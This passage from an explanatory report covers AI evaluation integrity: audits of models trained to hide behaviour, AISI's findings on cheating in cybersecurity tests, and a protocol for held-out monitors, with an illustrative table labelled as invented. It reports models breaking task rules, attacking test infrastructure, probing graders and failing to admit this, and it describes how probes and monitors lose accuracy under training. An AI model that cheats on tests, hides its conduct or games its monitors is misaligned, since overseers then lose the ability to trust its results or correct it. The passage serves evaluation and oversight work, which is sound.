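Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training targets had nothing planted in them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and rarely accused harmless models. But its realism score was only 14.0, about the same as the larger model's 13.1. They also cite earlier work in which production auditing systems largely failed against models trained to resist them, so a clean audit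 is weak evidence about a model that may have learned to hide something.

### Reading the transcripts

All these designs can give a false score if the model finds a shortcut, so evaluators also need to check how it got its answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reviews transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI counted a model as cheating when it broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models searched the web for solutions, attacked the computers running the test and probed the grading software for answers.

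The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of two to three points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

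These are rates of attempted cheating, and they don't show how much cheating inflated scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. CAISI found many attempts in its logs but few successes on most benchmarks. The true rate of attempts may be higher than AISI reported, because AISI searched the transcripts with a language model, which can miss cases.

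Easier checks were unreliable. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Evaluators therefore have to review what a model did as well as what it wrote.

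Manual review is slow, which is a serious problem when an outside evaluator has only days before a release. An automated reviewer is faster, but it is another monitor, and training against it carries the usual risks. The safest use of a transcript reviewer is to correct the test by closing the loophole or discarding the affected runs.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to stop a coding agent from bypassing access restrictions. Before training, its engineers list every channel that could influence a decision, including informal ones such as reading transcripts, because they can't hold out a channel they have forgotten they are using. They also write down what each channel can't detect. Yu and colleagues recommend such statements for safety benchmarks, but found them in only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

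The next step is to decide which channels to keep out of training. In this example, training will penalise the agent for behaviour that monitor A flags as suspicious, and will use tests based on half of the known incidents. Monitor B, a probe, the other incidents and the access logs stay out. The logs record whether the agent actually bypassed a restriction.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports this second step with experiments in which AI agents invented training methods that raised scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also reduced the targeted failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Without those held-out checks, the researchers could not have distinguished these methods from ones that only fitted the benchmarks.

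The third step is a control. The engineers train another copy of the agent on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but without the penalty or the incident tests. These invented results show why it matters:

| Channel | Before | Control copy | Tuned copy | Tuned minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses in access logs | 20% | 24% | 9% | −15 points |
| Monitor A, AUROC | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
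| Monitor B, AUROC | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | −0.14 |

The agent's logged behaviour improved. Monitor B got worse, but most of its loss also occurred in the control copy, so the penalty and incident tests probably didn't cause it. The probe lost far more in the tuned copy than in the control, so the developer should stop relying on it. The evidence for including a control is strong, because Aether saw monitors get worse without any penalty, as did Anwar and colleagues.

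The fourth step is to train fresh copies of the model against each channel in turn and measure the effect on all the others. These effects are worth measuring because Aether's researchers could not have predicted some of the ones they found. Three runs for each of monitor A, monitor B and the probe, plus three control runs, make 12 training runs. Most developers could afford this only with a smaller model, and it is unknown whether the pattern in a small model also holds in a large one.

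Next, the engineers reset the thresholds of the monitors that still work. They collect 1,000 new sessions in which the tuned agent behaved properly, according to the logs, and set monitor B's threshold so that it flags ten of them. The monitor's actual false positive rate is then about 1%, give or take roughly 0.6 percentage points. They also need new examples of misconduct to measure how much the monitor still catches at that threshold. The need to reset thresholds follows from how they work, so it doesn't take an experiment to establish.

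The last step is to limit how often anyone looks at the held-out results during training. The engineers log each look, and they move any channel whose results led them to change the training to the tuned list. If they need regular feedback, a method such as the Ladder can restrict what each report reveals. The proofs behind such methods are sound, but they don't cover a model that recognises the test.

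Some tests should stay sealed until the agent is finished. Suppose the engineers seal three sets of 300 cases and will release the agent if it completes one set without bypassing a restriction. An agent that bypasses restrictions in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing one set (0.99³⁰⁰). If the engineers respond to each failure with a repair that doesn't work and then open the next set, the agent's chance of passing at least one of the three is about 14%. Using sets of about 410 cases would lower that to about 5%.
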